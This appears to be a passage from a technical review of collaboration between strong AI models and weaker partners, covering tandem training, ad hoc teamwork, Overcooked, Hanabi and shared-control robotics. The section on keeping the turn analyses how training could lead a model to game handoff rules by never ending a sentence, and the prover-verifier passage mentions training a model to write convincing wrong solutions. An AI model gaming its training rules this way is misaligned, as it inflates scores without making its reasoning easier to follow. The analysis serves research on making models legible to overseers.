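Here π is the strong model's probability of writing token y_t, given the problem x and all the text before it, and E is an average over joint answers. Lowering L makes the strong model's words more likely when they were part of a better-than-average answer and less likely when they were part of a worse one. The weak model's words affect the reward, but the strong model does not learn to copy them. The full rule also limits how far one update can move the model. Ordinary RLVR uses the same formula with the strong model writing every token, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the partner.

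The results use a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem is correct. Researchers usually estimate it by collecting a larger number of attempts, n, and counting the correct ones, c:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n. With two correct answers in eight attempts, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is about 79%. Pass@4 therefore overstates the success rate for a person who gets only one attempt or can't tell which of four answers is right.

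In the main test, the two models took turns writing reasoning steps. Handoff robustness is the pair's score as a percentage of the strong model's solo score. The table gives averages over four sets of competition-level problems. Two rows show ordinary RLVR with a penalty for departing from the weak model's word probabilities.

| Training of the strong model | Alone (pass@4) | With the weak partner (pass@4) | Handoff robustness |
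|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLVR | 55.6% | 52.4% | 94.3% |
| Ordinary RLVR, stopped earlier | 53.1% | 50.6% | 95.2% |
| Ordinary RLVR, light penalty | 55.2% | 52.1% | 94.3% |
| Ordinary RLVR, heavy penalty | 50.2% | 49.2% | 98.0% |
| Tandem RLVR | 54.9% | 54.7% | 99.8% |

The tandem-trained model scores about as well as the ordinary one when working alone, given standard errors of about two points. Its score barely drops when it works with the weak partner.

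The 99.8% figure slightly overstates the tandem pair's performance, because the tandem-trained model had a slightly lower solo score than the ordinary model. The tandem pair reaches 98.5% of the ordinary model's solo score. Its accuracy is 2.3 points higher than the ordinary pair's. In a problem-by-problem comparison on three of the four sets, the tandem pair leads by 1.9 points for pass@4 and 1.4 points for a single attempt, and neither lead looks like chance. But these tests account only for the choice of problems, not for how much the result would vary if the researchers repeated the training. When the model writing each step was chosen by coin flip, the lead at pass@8 shrank from 3.1 points to 1.6.

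In the penalty rows, the strong model was penalized directly for drifting from the weak one, which should be a simpler way to keep the two close. The light penalty changed nothing, and the heavy one held back the model's skill. The heavy penalty's 98.0% robustness is high only because the model had less skill to lose, and its pair is the worst in the table. A penalty discourages every departure from the weak model's habits, including those that improve the reasoning, while the joint reward discourages only departures that tend to end in a wrong answer.

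The tandem-trained model also used more connecting phrases, such as "This gives", and fewer headings, bold labels and horizontal rules than the ordinary model. Its text was easier for the weak model to predict, with surprisal per token 8.6% lower on average. Nearly all of that reduction came at steps that make sense only in light of earlier ones, such as "So L = 3 works", where a partner taking over would most easily lose track of the reasoning. Tandem training took 9.4 hours, compared with 7.8 for ordinary training.

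### Keeping the turn by never ending the sentence

Jiao and colleagues trained with handoffs at word boundaries to prevent endless sentences. An example shows how much a strong model could gain from them.

Suppose an answer takes ten steps, the strong model never makes an error, and the weak model makes a fatal error in one step out of twenty. If each step is a sentence and a coin flip decides which model writes each sentence, the pair succeeds 78% of the time. Now suppose the strong model joins its steps with semicolons, so that on its first turn it writes all the remaining steps as one sentence. The weak model then writes only the steps before that turn, which raises the pair's success rate to 95% without making the strong model's reasoning any easier to follow.

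Training would produce this trick even if nobody intended it. Some joint answers happen to contain long sentences by the strong model, and those answers are correct more often than average, so each update makes full stops a little less likely. The trick helps more when the gap in skill is wider, so the incentive to use it is greatest with the partners who most need help. If the weak model erred in only one step out of a hundred, the trick would raise the success rate only from 95% to 99%.

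Handoffs at word boundaries make the trick hard to use in English, since a model can hardly write English without starting new words. But a long formula may contain no spaces, so a model could keep the turn through a whole derivation by writing it in symbols. Jiao and colleagues therefore added a second rule that forces a coin toss after 32 tokens without one. They chose 32 because it prevented one model from monopolizing the answer in early runs. The rule limits the incentive without removing it, since a model can still keep the turn longer by writing 32 tokens of algebra than by writing one word of English.

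Tossing the coin at every token would close the gap completely, but the models would keep interrupting each other mid-word. Handoffs are safest when the strong model can't influence their timing, but these are also the least natural, because people pass work on when a step or task is finished, and the partner doing the work usually decides when that is.

### Continuing without understanding

West and colleagues call a partial solution intelligible to a partner if that partner can continue it without derailing it. This makes intelligibility easy to measure, but a pair can succeed for reasons that have little to do with understanding. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that division of labour, error correction and partly independent reasoning could also explain success.

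The strong model can raise the joint score without making its own reasoning easier to follow, most obviously by getting better at correcting errors in the weak model's reasoning. When a coin toss decides who writes each word, the strong model soon gets the turn back, and even under strict alternation it writes every second step. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) trains this skill directly by having a teacher model continue from a student's partial reasoning and rewarding correct final answers.

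When control passes only once, the first model cannot clean up after the second. In *Beyond Correctness*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) cut a model's reasoning at a random point between 30% and 90% of its length and had a smaller, frozen model finish it. The first model earned a reward if the smaller one got the right answer. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, this training made the reasoning easier to continue than ordinary RLVR did, wherever the cut fell. The first model's solo accuracy was 77.0%, compared with 76.2% under ordinary RLVR. Under ordinary RLVR, the smaller model's success also fell late in training, while the first model's own accuracy held steady. So a strong model can learn to leave better starting points as well as to clean up afterwards.

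The benefit again depended on the partner. With a smaller model from a different family as the receiver, solo accuracy was 74.0%, lower than under ordinary RLVR. When Lee and colleagues trained a Llama model instead of a Qwen model, its solo accuracy was 45.0%, compared with 50.0% under ordinary RLVR.

Even after a single handoff, the weak model may succeed by ignoring the text it received. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, interrupted models with reasoning about a different question. The small model Qwen3-1.7B still reached the right answer 98.4% of the time on problems it could reliably solve alone. A correct continuation from such a model is therefore poor evidence that it used the preceding text.

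A better test uses problems that the weak model can't solve by itself. Li and Goyal gave ten models the opening part of a stronger model's correct reasoning on mathematics problems that all ten nearly always failed, and none solved more than 9.2% of them. On coding problems the best score was 47.3%, but most of the reasoning the models received already contained the answer. This suggests that much of the success in handoff experiments may come from problems the weak partner could solve alone. Jiao and colleagues' weak model was capable and lacked only the extra training, so their 99.8% result is little evidence about much weaker partners.

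Weak models can take in what they read without judging whether it is right. In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) passed reasoning between five models after removing any stated answers. On medical calculations, agreement between the models rose from 25% to as much as 66%, and some of that agreement was on the same wrong answer. One of the stronger models got 43% right with its own reasoning and 24% with reasoning from the weakest model. A model that follows its partner this readily would be easy to work with, but it couldn't be relied on to catch the partner's mistakes.

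Roytburg and colleagues tested directly whether reasoning that is easier to continue is also easier to check. On mathematics, weak models were most reliable at flagging errors from the models whose reasoning was easiest to continue. On graduate-level science questions, this relationship disappeared once the researchers controlled for the length of the reasoning. Mathematical steps can be checked from the text alone, but a scientific argument may depend on facts the weak model lacks. A weak model's ability to continue a piece of reasoning is therefore some evidence that it can check that reasoning, but only when the text contains everything needed for the check.

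### Human readers

So far, all the weak partners have been language models. No published experiment seems to have tested whether a person can take over half-finished reasoning from a tandem-trained model. The case for human partners therefore rests on studies in which people judged or rated text but didn't have to continue it.

The most encouraging result is from Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained a model to write solutions to grade-school problems that a much smaller model could recognize as correct. They also had it practise writing convincing wrong solutions, so that the smaller model learned to check carefully. As training went on, people working under a time limit also became better at judging the honest solutions. Tandem training would need clarity to a small model to carry over to people in this way. However,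 the model solved fewer problems than one trained only for correct answers, and people became worse at spotting the errors in the deliberately wrong solutions.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained four small models on different kinds of written reasoning and asked 100 people to rate the same kinds. Raw reasoning from DeepSeek R1 was the best training material for three of the four models, but people rated it the hardest to follow. Learning from examples differs from continuing an unfinished task, but the study shows that text that works very well for a small model can be hard for people to follow. Pal and colleagues, however, found that people preferred reasoning that led other models to agree, although only 15 people took part and they compared only four kinds of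 reasoning.

Jiao and colleagues want to replace the frozen partner with models that match people at particular skill levels. Maia served this purpose in chess, and they consider the lack of a comparable model for general language the main obstacle.

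## Working with an unfamiliar partner

The adaptive chess agents did best with a model of their exact partner and performed worse as the partner became less familiar. A person working with an AI for the first time has no such model. Researchers call this problem ad hoc teamwork, which means cooperating with a new partner without agreeing on rules beforehand.

In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) challenged the field to create an agent that works efficiently and robustly with unknown teammates on tasks they can all contribute to. In their example, a cyclist falls in a foreign park and several strangers run to help. The strangers have no common language, and nobody knows who has a phone or first-aid training, but they must quickly decide who does what.

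They also proposed a test in which the tester removes a random member from a team that can do the task and puts the agent in the empty place. The tester repeats this with many teams and tasks, gives a rival agent the same places, and compares the two agents' totals. The ranking holds only for the pool of teammates in the test. For example, the chess agent Expector is a better teammate than Leela in a pool of Maias, but a worse one in a pool of weakened Stockfishes.

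### Working out what kind of partner it is

A common approach is to keep a list of partner types, each with its own partner model and a probability. Whenever the partner acts, the AI updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule:

P(type | action) = P(action | type) · P(type) / P(action)

A type becomes more probable if it predicted the action better than the other types did. The AI then estimates the value of each of its options by averaging over the types.

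Suppose the engine is choosing between the sharp move A and the quiet move B, and a fair coin decides who moves next. The engine assigns a 40% probability to its partner being "able" and 60% to its partner being "shaky". An able partner finds the follow-up to a move like A 80% of the time, and a shaky partner finds it 30% of the time. Both handle quiet positions equally well, so B is worth 0.7425 as before. The average chance of a correct follow-up to A is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.50, which makes A worth 0.725, so the engine plays B.

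Later, the partner faces a similarly hard position and finds the right move. The update is:

P(able | found it) = (0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.32 / 0.50 = 0.64

If the same choice comes up again, the average chance of a correct follow-up is now 62%. The value of A is 0.767, and the engine plays it. If the partner had missed the move, the probability of "able" would have dropped to 16% and the value of A to 0.683.

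An engine that always plays B may never learn that its partner is able, because both types of partner do equally well in quiet positions. At the starting probabilities, playing A once lowers the expected value by only 0.0175, while knowing for certain that the partner is able would raise it by 0.0875 at every later choice of this kind. A slightly worse move can therefore be worth playing if it tests the partner and the game is long enough.

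### Types learned from earlier teammates

The list of types has to come from somewhere, and the real partner may not be on it. Barrett and Stone (2015), in *Cooperating with Unknown Teammates in Complex Domains*, used an algorithm called PLASTIC, which learns its types from earlier teammates. It also replaces Bayes' rule with a gentler update. Under Bayes' rule, a type that gave zero probability to something the partner then does is ruled out for good, even if it had predicted everything else correctly. PLASTIC instead uses

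new weight = old weight × (1 − η · (1 − P(action | type)))

and rescales the weights to add up to 1. The constant η is at most 0.5, and Barrett and Stone set it to 0.1, so a single wrong prediction costs a type at most a tenth of its weight before rescaling.

The drawback is that the AI adapts to its partner more slowly. In the chess example, finding the hard move would raise the probability of "able" only from 40% to 41%, and the partner would have to find eight such moves in a row before the engine switched to A. The delay matters less in a task with many small actions, such as football, than in one where a partner makes only a few informative decisions.

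In *Making Friends on the Fly*, Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues describe one of PLASTIC's two versions, which plans ahead with a tree search. For each line of play it explores, the search picks a partner type at random, weighted by the current probabilities, so the results average over the types. They tested the planning part in a game where four predators chase a prey on a grid, with teammates whose behaviour the agent knew. On the largest grid, the team caught the prey about 15 times in 500 steps when the agent planned, and about six times when it copied its teammates. Imitation works poorly when the others play badly, which is also why a second Maia made such a bad chess partner.

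The other version is for tasks too complex to plan through. Barrett and Stone used it in simulated football, where the agent joined an attack against a defending side. The agent had practised 100,000 attacks with each of seven teams and learned a separate policy for each team. Other groups had written nearly all of these teams for the RoboCup robot-football competition. In the test, the agent watched how its teammates moved and followed the policy for the team they most resembled.

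Within 25 attacks, an agent that used its teammates' movements to work out which team it had joined scored about as often as an agent that already knew. A single policy trained on all seven teams did worse. So did an agent that tried the seven policies and judged them by whether the team scored. A goal or a miss comes only once per attack and depends heavily on luck, while every movement gives some information about who the teammates are.

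However, the unknown team was always one of the seven, so the agent only had to recognize a team it already knew. The tests in *Making Friends on the Fly* come closer to working with a new partner, because they included more than 40 unfamiliar teams in the chasing game and seven in football. Barrett and colleagues report that the agent still found useful similarities to earlier teammates.

### Leading a partner to a better plan

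If an AI and its partner each only adapt to the other, they can get stuck in a mediocre routine that neither has a reason to leave. *Teaching and Leading an Ad Hoc Teammate* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2013) shows how an AI can lead its partner out of it. In each round of the paper's game, the two players each choose one of three options at the same time, and the table gives the team's payoff for each pair of choices.

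| | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI plays 1 | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| AI plays 2 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| AI plays 3 | 0 | 33 | 40 |

The partner expects the AI to repeat its last choice and plays the best response to that choice. The two have settled on option 1, for 25 points a round. Option 1 is also the AI's best response to option 1, so an AI that only adapts to its partner will keep choosing it forever.

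The AI could switch straight to option 3. The team gets nothing that round because the partner is still playing 1, but the partner then switches to 3 and the team gets 40 in every later round. Or the AI could play 2 first, for 10 points. The partner responds with 2, the AI moves to 3 for 33 points, and the partner follows. Over the first four rounds, the team earns 100 points if the AI stays put, 105 if it switches straight to 3, and 108 if it plays 2 first.

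The best route depends on how the partner learns. Suppose the partner responds to the AI's last three choices instead of only the latest. The AI then has to repeat each step before the partner follows. Compared with earning 40 from the start, the jump loses 95 points in total and the gradual route loses 96. (The paper gives 106 for the gradual route because of an arithmetic error, but the jump is better either way.) If the partner never changes, leading is a mistake, because the AI gets 0 in every round it chooses option 3.

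A partner who makes random errors can change which outcome the AI should aim for, as well as how it should get there. In another of the paper's tables, one of the AI's options gives 70, 70, 98 or 100, depending on what the partner does, and another gives 70, 98, 99 or 80. With a reliable partner, the AI should aim for the 100. If the partner chooses at random 40% of the time, the option containing the 99 has the higher average, 94.1 against 93.8. The quiet move B was the better choice in chess for the same reason.

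Stone and colleagues also study a game in which a teacher and a learner take strict turns pulling the levers of three slot machines. The teacher knows how often each machine pays and can use all three. The learner can use only the two worse ones, and always picks whichever has paid better so far. Suppose the best machine pays one point 50% of the time, the learner's better machine 40% and its worse machine 16%. By bad luck, the learner has seen its better machine pay once in three pulls and its worse machine twice in five, so it is about to pick the worse one.

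The teacher can use the best machine, or give up 0.1 points on average to demonstrate the better of the learner's machines. With one round left, the teacher shouldn't demonstrate, because the expected benefit is only 0.096 points. With two rounds left, the learner has more time to use what it saw, so demonstrating raises the expected total from 1.32 to 1.354. Stone and colleagues also prove that the teacher should never demonstrate a machine that the learner was about to choose.

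All these calculations assume that the AI knows how its partner learns. This assumption is reasonable for an old robot whose program is available, but people are harder to predict. If the AI is wrong about how a person will respond, it may keep accepting worse results to teach the person something they never learn.

### Self-play meets people in Overcooked

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked to test how well AI systems work with people. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it for 20 points. Both cooks act at every time step rather than alternating control, but each still has to deal with what the other leaves behind, such as a half-filled pot or a blocked corridor.

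Self-play had already produced programs that beat the best humans at Go without playing any humans in training. Carroll and colleagues explain why this success need not carry over to cooperation. In a competitive game, an opponent's mistake can only help a program that plans for perfect play. In their example, the program gets 7 points instead of the 3 it expected. In the cooperative version, the program makes a move that would lead to 8 points if its partner played perfectly, but the partner chooses wrongly and the team gets 1.

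To train a better partner, researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and trained a network to imitate the players. They then used reinforcement learning to train an agent with this network as its partner. Sixty people each played in all five kitchens with one of three agents. In three kitchens, the agent trained with the imitation network did better than the agents trained only with other programs. In the other two, it did about as well as the best of them.

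In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents usually acted as if everyone would go round in one direction. When a person came the other way, the agent and the person kept colliding until the person gave way. The agent trained with the human model tended to follow the person's choice of route when it was carrying onions.

The human model helped less with real people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned the self-play agents' habits and worked around them, which the simulated partners could not do. If so, some of the self-play teams' points came from the human adapting to the AI, and a team score does not reflect whether an AI spares people that effort.

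Training with an imitation of a person might also help because the imitation behaves erratically, which exposes the agent to a wider variety of situations. This could help even if the imitation is nothing like a human. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely to be the main reason for the benefit, but suggested that self-play might work better if one agent had to learn many different kitchens.

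*OvercookedV2* (2025) gives some evidence that variety in training matters. If a person in the simplest kitchen leaves plates on several counters, the original agents, including the one trained with a human model, can stop making progress. Some stand in a corner, and others keep putting down and picking up the same onion. They can still do every step needed for the next soup, but they fail because the kitchen looks unlike anything in their training, a problem that has little to do with understanding people.

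### Training with many partners

Much of the later work is on zero-shot coordination, the study of agents that must cooperate with partners they have never practiced with. Researchers usually train a single agent with a large and varied population of partners. Some create the partners by self-play, and others train a generative model to produce new ones.

Fictitious co-play trains several agents separately by self-play, each from different random starting settings so that they develop different habits. It also keeps copies from the early and middle stages of training to serve as less skilled partners. A final agent then learns by playing with all of them. The method needs no human data, but the training partners have to vary in the ways that people will.

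People differ in what they want as well as in skill. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and makes only tomato soup, although onion soup is faster. Every agent in a population trained to score points makes onion soup. A fictitious co-play agent trained with that population spoiled the tomato soup because it had never trained with a partner that made only tomato soup.

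Other researchers deliberately make the partners differ. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) introduced CoMeDi, a method that trains agents to follow mutually incompatible conventions, then trains a final agent to handle all of them. In the ring-shaped kitchen, 25 people played with four agents. People averaged 3.25 with an expert human partner. Only the CoMeDi agent had a higher average, and the difference was barely statistically significant.

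Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, vary the kitchens as well as the partners. They follow up work by Jha and colleagues (2025), who found that a self-play agent trained in many kitchens cooperates fairly well with people, as Carroll and colleagues had suspected. Zhang and colleagues first train six such agents, keep early, middle and late copies of each, and then train a new agent with all the copies across many kitchens. The new agent also has to predict what the kitchen will look like at the next time step, which it can only do well by anticipating its partner.

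In their experiment, 73 people played with this agent and five earlier ones, including fictitious co-play and CoMeDi, in two kitchens. The new agent had the highest average score in both. People also rated it as more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way. It had never trained in either kitchen, whereas four of the five earlier agents had trained separately in each.

The agent also seems to estimate how skilled its partner is. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from the network's internal state whether the current partner was an early, middle or late copy. The classifier did better than chance and improved as the game went on. It could not make useful predictions from the internal state of the corresponding self-play agent, which had never trained with weaker partners. When the partners were people, the estimates loosely matched the players'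 self-reported Overcooked experience.

Zhang and colleagues give an example of how this changes the agent's behaviour. The agent is holding an onion between two pots. With a well-trained partner, it usually puts the onion in the nearest pot, expecting the partner to add the next one. With a poorly trained partner, it tends to walk to the other pot, which needs only one more onion, so that at least one soup starts cooking. This is the same choice as between moves A and B, but nobody gave the agent a partner model or told it to calculate an average.

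### When the convention is a matter of timing

Training with varied partners helps only if they vary in the right way. In *When Will You Hand It Over?*, Khoshnazar, Degany and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to take a parcel from a simulated giver. The robot and giver learned together by self-play in two separate training runs. The robot completed 95% and 90% of handovers with the giver it had trained with, but only 31% in each run with unfamiliar scripted partners.

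The researchers looked for the cause by changing one thing at a time about the partner the robot had trained with. Removing the partner's small corrections to the parcel's position or angle made almost no difference. Delaying the partner's start by one second cut success from 95% to 6% in one run and from 87% to 34% in the other. The two had been trained to finish quickly, so the partner always started at once, and the robot had learned to grab the parcel at a fixed moment.

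The training already included copies of the giver from earlier stages, but they all started immediately too. Khoshnazar and colleagues then made the giver wait a random time of up to one second, without telling the robot how long. After some further training, success with the unfamiliar partners rose to about 80%. With the same amount of extra training but no delays, it reached only 35% and 41%.

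The improvement did not extend to scripted partners that let go only once the robot held still and withdrew for good if it moved the parcel more than three centimetres before then. The robot succeeded with them at most 4% of the time, both before and after the new training. No people took part, and a person's timing varies in more ways than a random delay. But the results show that a skilled agent can depend on something so regular in training that its designers didn't notice it.

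### Hanabi and the meaning of a hint

Hanabi is a cooperative card game with strict turns. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees everyone's cards except their own. On a turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or use one of a limited number of hints to tell another player which of that player's cards have a certain colour or number. The team has to play the cards of each colour in order.

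Because hints are scarce, good players use them to convey more than their literal meaning, but a stranger may not know the code. Carroll and colleagues mention programs trained together that used "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was safe to play. This works between the two programs, but a person told "red" would look at the red cards.

*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) tested two AI agents that used models of human play. In two-player games, strangers partnered with either an agent or a human expert who had more than 500 hours of experience. Random usernames hid the players' identities, and the agents paused before difficult moves so that their speed wouldn't give them away. Overall, both agents scored higher than the experts.

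With less experienced partners, the agents tended to do better than the experts did, but with expert partners, the experts did clearly better. A natural explanation is that experts share conventions that beginners don't know. But each group played few games, and advanced players rarely play this two-player version or play with strangers, so the overall result doesn't show that the agents were better at Hanabi.

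A good score also doesn't mean people like the partner. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had people play Hanabi with a rule-based program and with a learned agent designed to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. The scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred the rule-based program.

*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) replaces human partners with programs trained on a large collection of human Hanabi games, because experiments with people are slow and hard to repeat. Researchers get 3,079 of the games to learn from and submit their agents to play with these human-like programs in teams of two or three. The organizers keep the programs on their own system instead of publishing them, so an agent can't use an exact copy to simulate its partner, which Expector could do in chess. The programs are still limited as substitutes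 for people, because they won't get annoyed or learn the AI's habits over an evening.

### Unfamiliar or just weaker

A self-play agent can score badly with a person because the person plays less well, or because the agent misjudges what the person will do. Part of Carroll and colleagues' experiment with simulated partners makes it possible to separate the two. They trained a "gold standard" agent directly with the simulated human that they used for testing, so that it knew its partner as well as it could. Write S(x, y) for the score of x and y together. The drop in a self-play agent's score is then

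S(self, self) − S(self, human) = [S(self, self) − S(gold, human)] + [S(gold, human) − S(self, human)]

The first bracket is the score lost because the partner is weaker, even when the AI knows that partner well, and the second is the score lost because the AI doesn't know its partner. Both were positive in the simulations. With the simulated human, the gold-standard agent scored less than self-play agents did with each other, and the self-play agents scored far less than the gold-standard agent. No adaptation can recover the first loss, so comparing a human–AI team with a pair of AIs makes the AI look like a worse partner than it is.

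The second bracket still mixes two kinds of ignorance. An agent may not know its partner's conventions, such as which way round the kitchen the partner prefers to walk, or it may misjudge the partner's skill and not expect a dropped plate. An AI that meets an unfamiliar convention should learn it or lead the partner to a better one, and can then rely on the partner completely. An AI with an error-prone partner should choose actions that still work after a mistake, however long the two have played together.

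A partner's actions often fit both low skill and unfamiliar conventions. Suppose a Hanabi player ignores a hint and discards a card the team needed. The player may be a beginner, or an expert for whom that hint means something else. In the Bayesian example, the engine had only two partner types, "able" and "shaky", so it would have treated every surprising move as evidence of weakness, including a good move from a plan it didn't model. Adding more types would help, but the AI would then need more evidence to tell them apart.

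Comparing independently trained agents of equal skill isolates the effect of conventions, but the effect of skill is harder to isolate. Early copies of an agent, such as those in the population of Zhang and colleagues, are weak, but a half-trained network doesn't make the same mistakes as a human beginner. Their agent's estimates did loosely match people's experience, which suggests some overlap between the two kinds of mistakes.

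Another drawback of Overcooked as a test of working with weaker partners is that one cook can make and deliver soup alone in most of its kitchens. An agent can therefore raise the team's score by doing more of the work and staying out of the person's way. A chess engine can't do this when a coin toss decides whether it or its club-player partner makes each move, because the partner will make about half of the moves whatever the engine does.

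## Repairing a partner's action before, during and after it happens

An AI that knows its partner well can leave that partner in easier situations, but some of the partner's actions will still be poor. The AI can remove bad options before the partner acts, blend its own input with the partner's during the action, or use its next turn to repair the damage afterwards. The earlier it steps in, the more harm it can prevent, but the less it has seen of what the partner is trying to do.

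### Narrowing the choices

Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, built a system in which an AI shortens the list of available actions and a person picks from the rest. (Hand and brain chess also restricts the choice, but only by type of piece, so a terrible knight move stays available.)

The system starts from the AI's score for every action, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The best action is always on the list. Any other action joins it if

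score of the action + W ≥ best score − ε

ε sets how much freedom the person has. At ε = 1 every action is available, and at ε = 0 usually only the AI's top-ranked action is. W is a random bonus, averaging less than 0.01 in the experiment, that makes the results change smoothly with ε, so a search procedure can try a few values of ε, drop the ranges that do badly and look more closely at the others.

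The researchers tested the system with a game about a forest fire on a ten-by-ten grid. At each step, the player puts out one burning tile while the other fires may spread to neighbouring trees. Burnt tiles never grow back. The AI was a network trained on the game by reinforcement learning. Altogether, 1,600 people played 16,000 games with different values of ε.

With ε at about 0.1, the best setting, people did 29.65% better than people with a free choice and 2.31% better than the AI alone. This is synergy, meaning that the team did better than its best member alone, but the margin was small. The results count tiles that catch fire, so if the AI lost 50 tiles in a typical game, the team would lose about 49. The researchers chose the best of many settings and measured it on the same games they used to choose it, which slightly overstates its advantage, although several other settings also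 beat the AI.

The players and the AI saw the same map, so the extra points must have come from people choosing well among options that the AI rated nearly equal. A person who knows something the AI doesn't, such as a doctor who has talked with the patient, might add more.

The AI's scores are solo values, which assume that the AI will also make the later choices. In the chess example from the first section, the sharp move A was worth 0.90 and the quiet move B 0.75 if the engine continued. With ε at 0.1, the list would contain A but not B, although B is much better for a weak player who has to continue unaided. This does no harm if the system also narrows the next choice, because the right follow-up to A scores far above the mistakes and will be the only move listed. If the help stops after one turn, the system has pushed the player into a position that an adaptive engine would avoid.

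A list is also harder to disregard than advice, because the person cannot choose a good action that the AI has underrated and left off. Straitouri and colleagues used the same ε in every situation but suggest that varying it might work better. They also point out that the method needs a set of separate actions to choose from, which a joystick does not provide.

### Blending towards a guessed goal

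The AI can repair a continuous movement while the person is making it. It usually does this with the weighted sum from the first section, in which α is the machine's share of the command and the rest is the person's. Suppose someone steers a robot arm 20 degrees to one side of a cup, and the machine steers straight towards the cup at the same speed. With α at 0.5, the arm moves 10 degrees off course.

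The correction helps only if the person wants the cup. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, therefore split the task into predicting what the user wants and deciding how much weight to give that prediction. The simplest prediction is the object nearest the hand, but this ignores where the hand came from. A better method asks how much of a detour the movement so far would be for each goal:

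P(goal | movement) ∝ P(goal) · exp(−extra cost)

The extra cost is the cost of the path so far plus the cost of the best path from here to the goal, minus the cost of the best path from the start to the goal. For example, a hand starts 50 cm from a canteen and 40 cm from a cup. After moving 30 cm, it is 22 cm from the canteen and 20 cm from the cup. The cup is nearer, but reaching it by this route would take 50 cm instead of 40, a detour of 10 cm. The detour for the canteen is only 2 cm. If each 5 cm of detour adds one unit of cost and both goals were equally likely at first, there is now an 83% chance that the hand is heading for the canteen.

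Dragan and Srinivasa let α depend on the robot's confidence in its prediction. One of their measures of confidence is zero beyond a set distance from the predicted goal and rises to 1 as the hand approaches it. "Timid" assistance keeps α low even when confidence is high, while "aggressive" assistance raises it even when confidence is low. In a study with eight users, aggressive assistance was preferable for hard tasks, and opinions were split on easy ones. In a later version, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa conclude that α should also depend on the robot's confidence in the user.

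A robot that waits until it is sure of one goal offers no help at the start, when several objects lie in roughly the same direction. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, avoid the wait by averaging over the goals:

Q(action) = Σ P(goal) · Q(action, for that goal)

Here Q is an expected cost, so the robot chooses the action with the lowest total. If moving forward brings the hand closer to every object, the robot can move forward without knowing which one the person wants. The method updates the probabilities using only the person's inputs. If it also counted the robot's own movements as evidence, the robot would become more certain of its first guess just by moving towards it.

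Javdani and colleagues calculated the cost for each goal by assuming that the person would stop steering and the robot would finish alone, so these are solo values again. The assumption is less risky with a robot arm than in chess because the robot recalculates after every small movement.

Ten people used joysticks to grasp a canteen, a block and a cup in a study comparing this method with ordinary predict-then-blend assistance. They were significantly faster with the new method and used less input, but they tended to prefer ordinary blending, though the difference in preference was not significant. One user disliked the feeling that the system had "a mind of its own".

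### Two good plans can make a collision

Averaging commands works when the machine's command is a better version of the person's, but it can fail badly when the two commands are good in different ways.

Suppose a robot hand is moving forward at 10 cm per second towards a box 30 cm ahead. The box is 20 cm wide and centred in the hand's path. The person steers left at 10 cm per second to avoid it, while the machine steers right at the same speed. Either plan would work alone, because after three seconds the hand would be 30 cm to one side, and the box extends only 10 cm to each side. With α at 0.5, the sideways commands cancel and the hand hits the box.

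If both keep to their plans, the hand ends up 30 × (1 − 2α) cm to the left. It hits the box whenever α is between one third and two thirds, so giving either partner more than two thirds of the control works better than splitting it evenly.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, compared three ways of setting α. Their machine partner was π0.5, a pretrained model that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. In all three, α is 1 while the person leaves the joystick alone. When the person steers, "takeover" sets α to 0 and fixed blending sets it to 0.5. The third rule makes α depend on how well the two commands agree:

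α = 1 / (1 + e^(−6 cos θ))

Here θ is the angle between the commands. The machine gets 99.8% of the control when they point the same way and 0.2% when they are exactly opposite.

The two simulated tasks were putting cups on plates and putting objects in drawers. People also used a real robot arm to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup while watching through a webcam. The table gives the success rates.

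| | Simulation (14 people) | Real arm (13 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Person alone | 44.0% | 34.5% |
| Fixed blending | 44.0% | 64.3% |
| Agreement-weighted blending | 75.0% | 67.2% |
| Human takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% |

Here the person repairs the machine's actions, but the arithmetic of blending is the same when the machine repairs the person's. The model fails eleven times out of twelve on its own, yet with human takeover it more than doubles people's success on the real arm. Takeover is alternating control, since only one partner steers at a time, and it did at least as well as fixed blending in both simulation and on the real arm. Takeover and agreement-weighted blending swapped ranks between the two settings. The published significance tests don't settle which of these two methods is better, because they compare each method with the person or the model alone.

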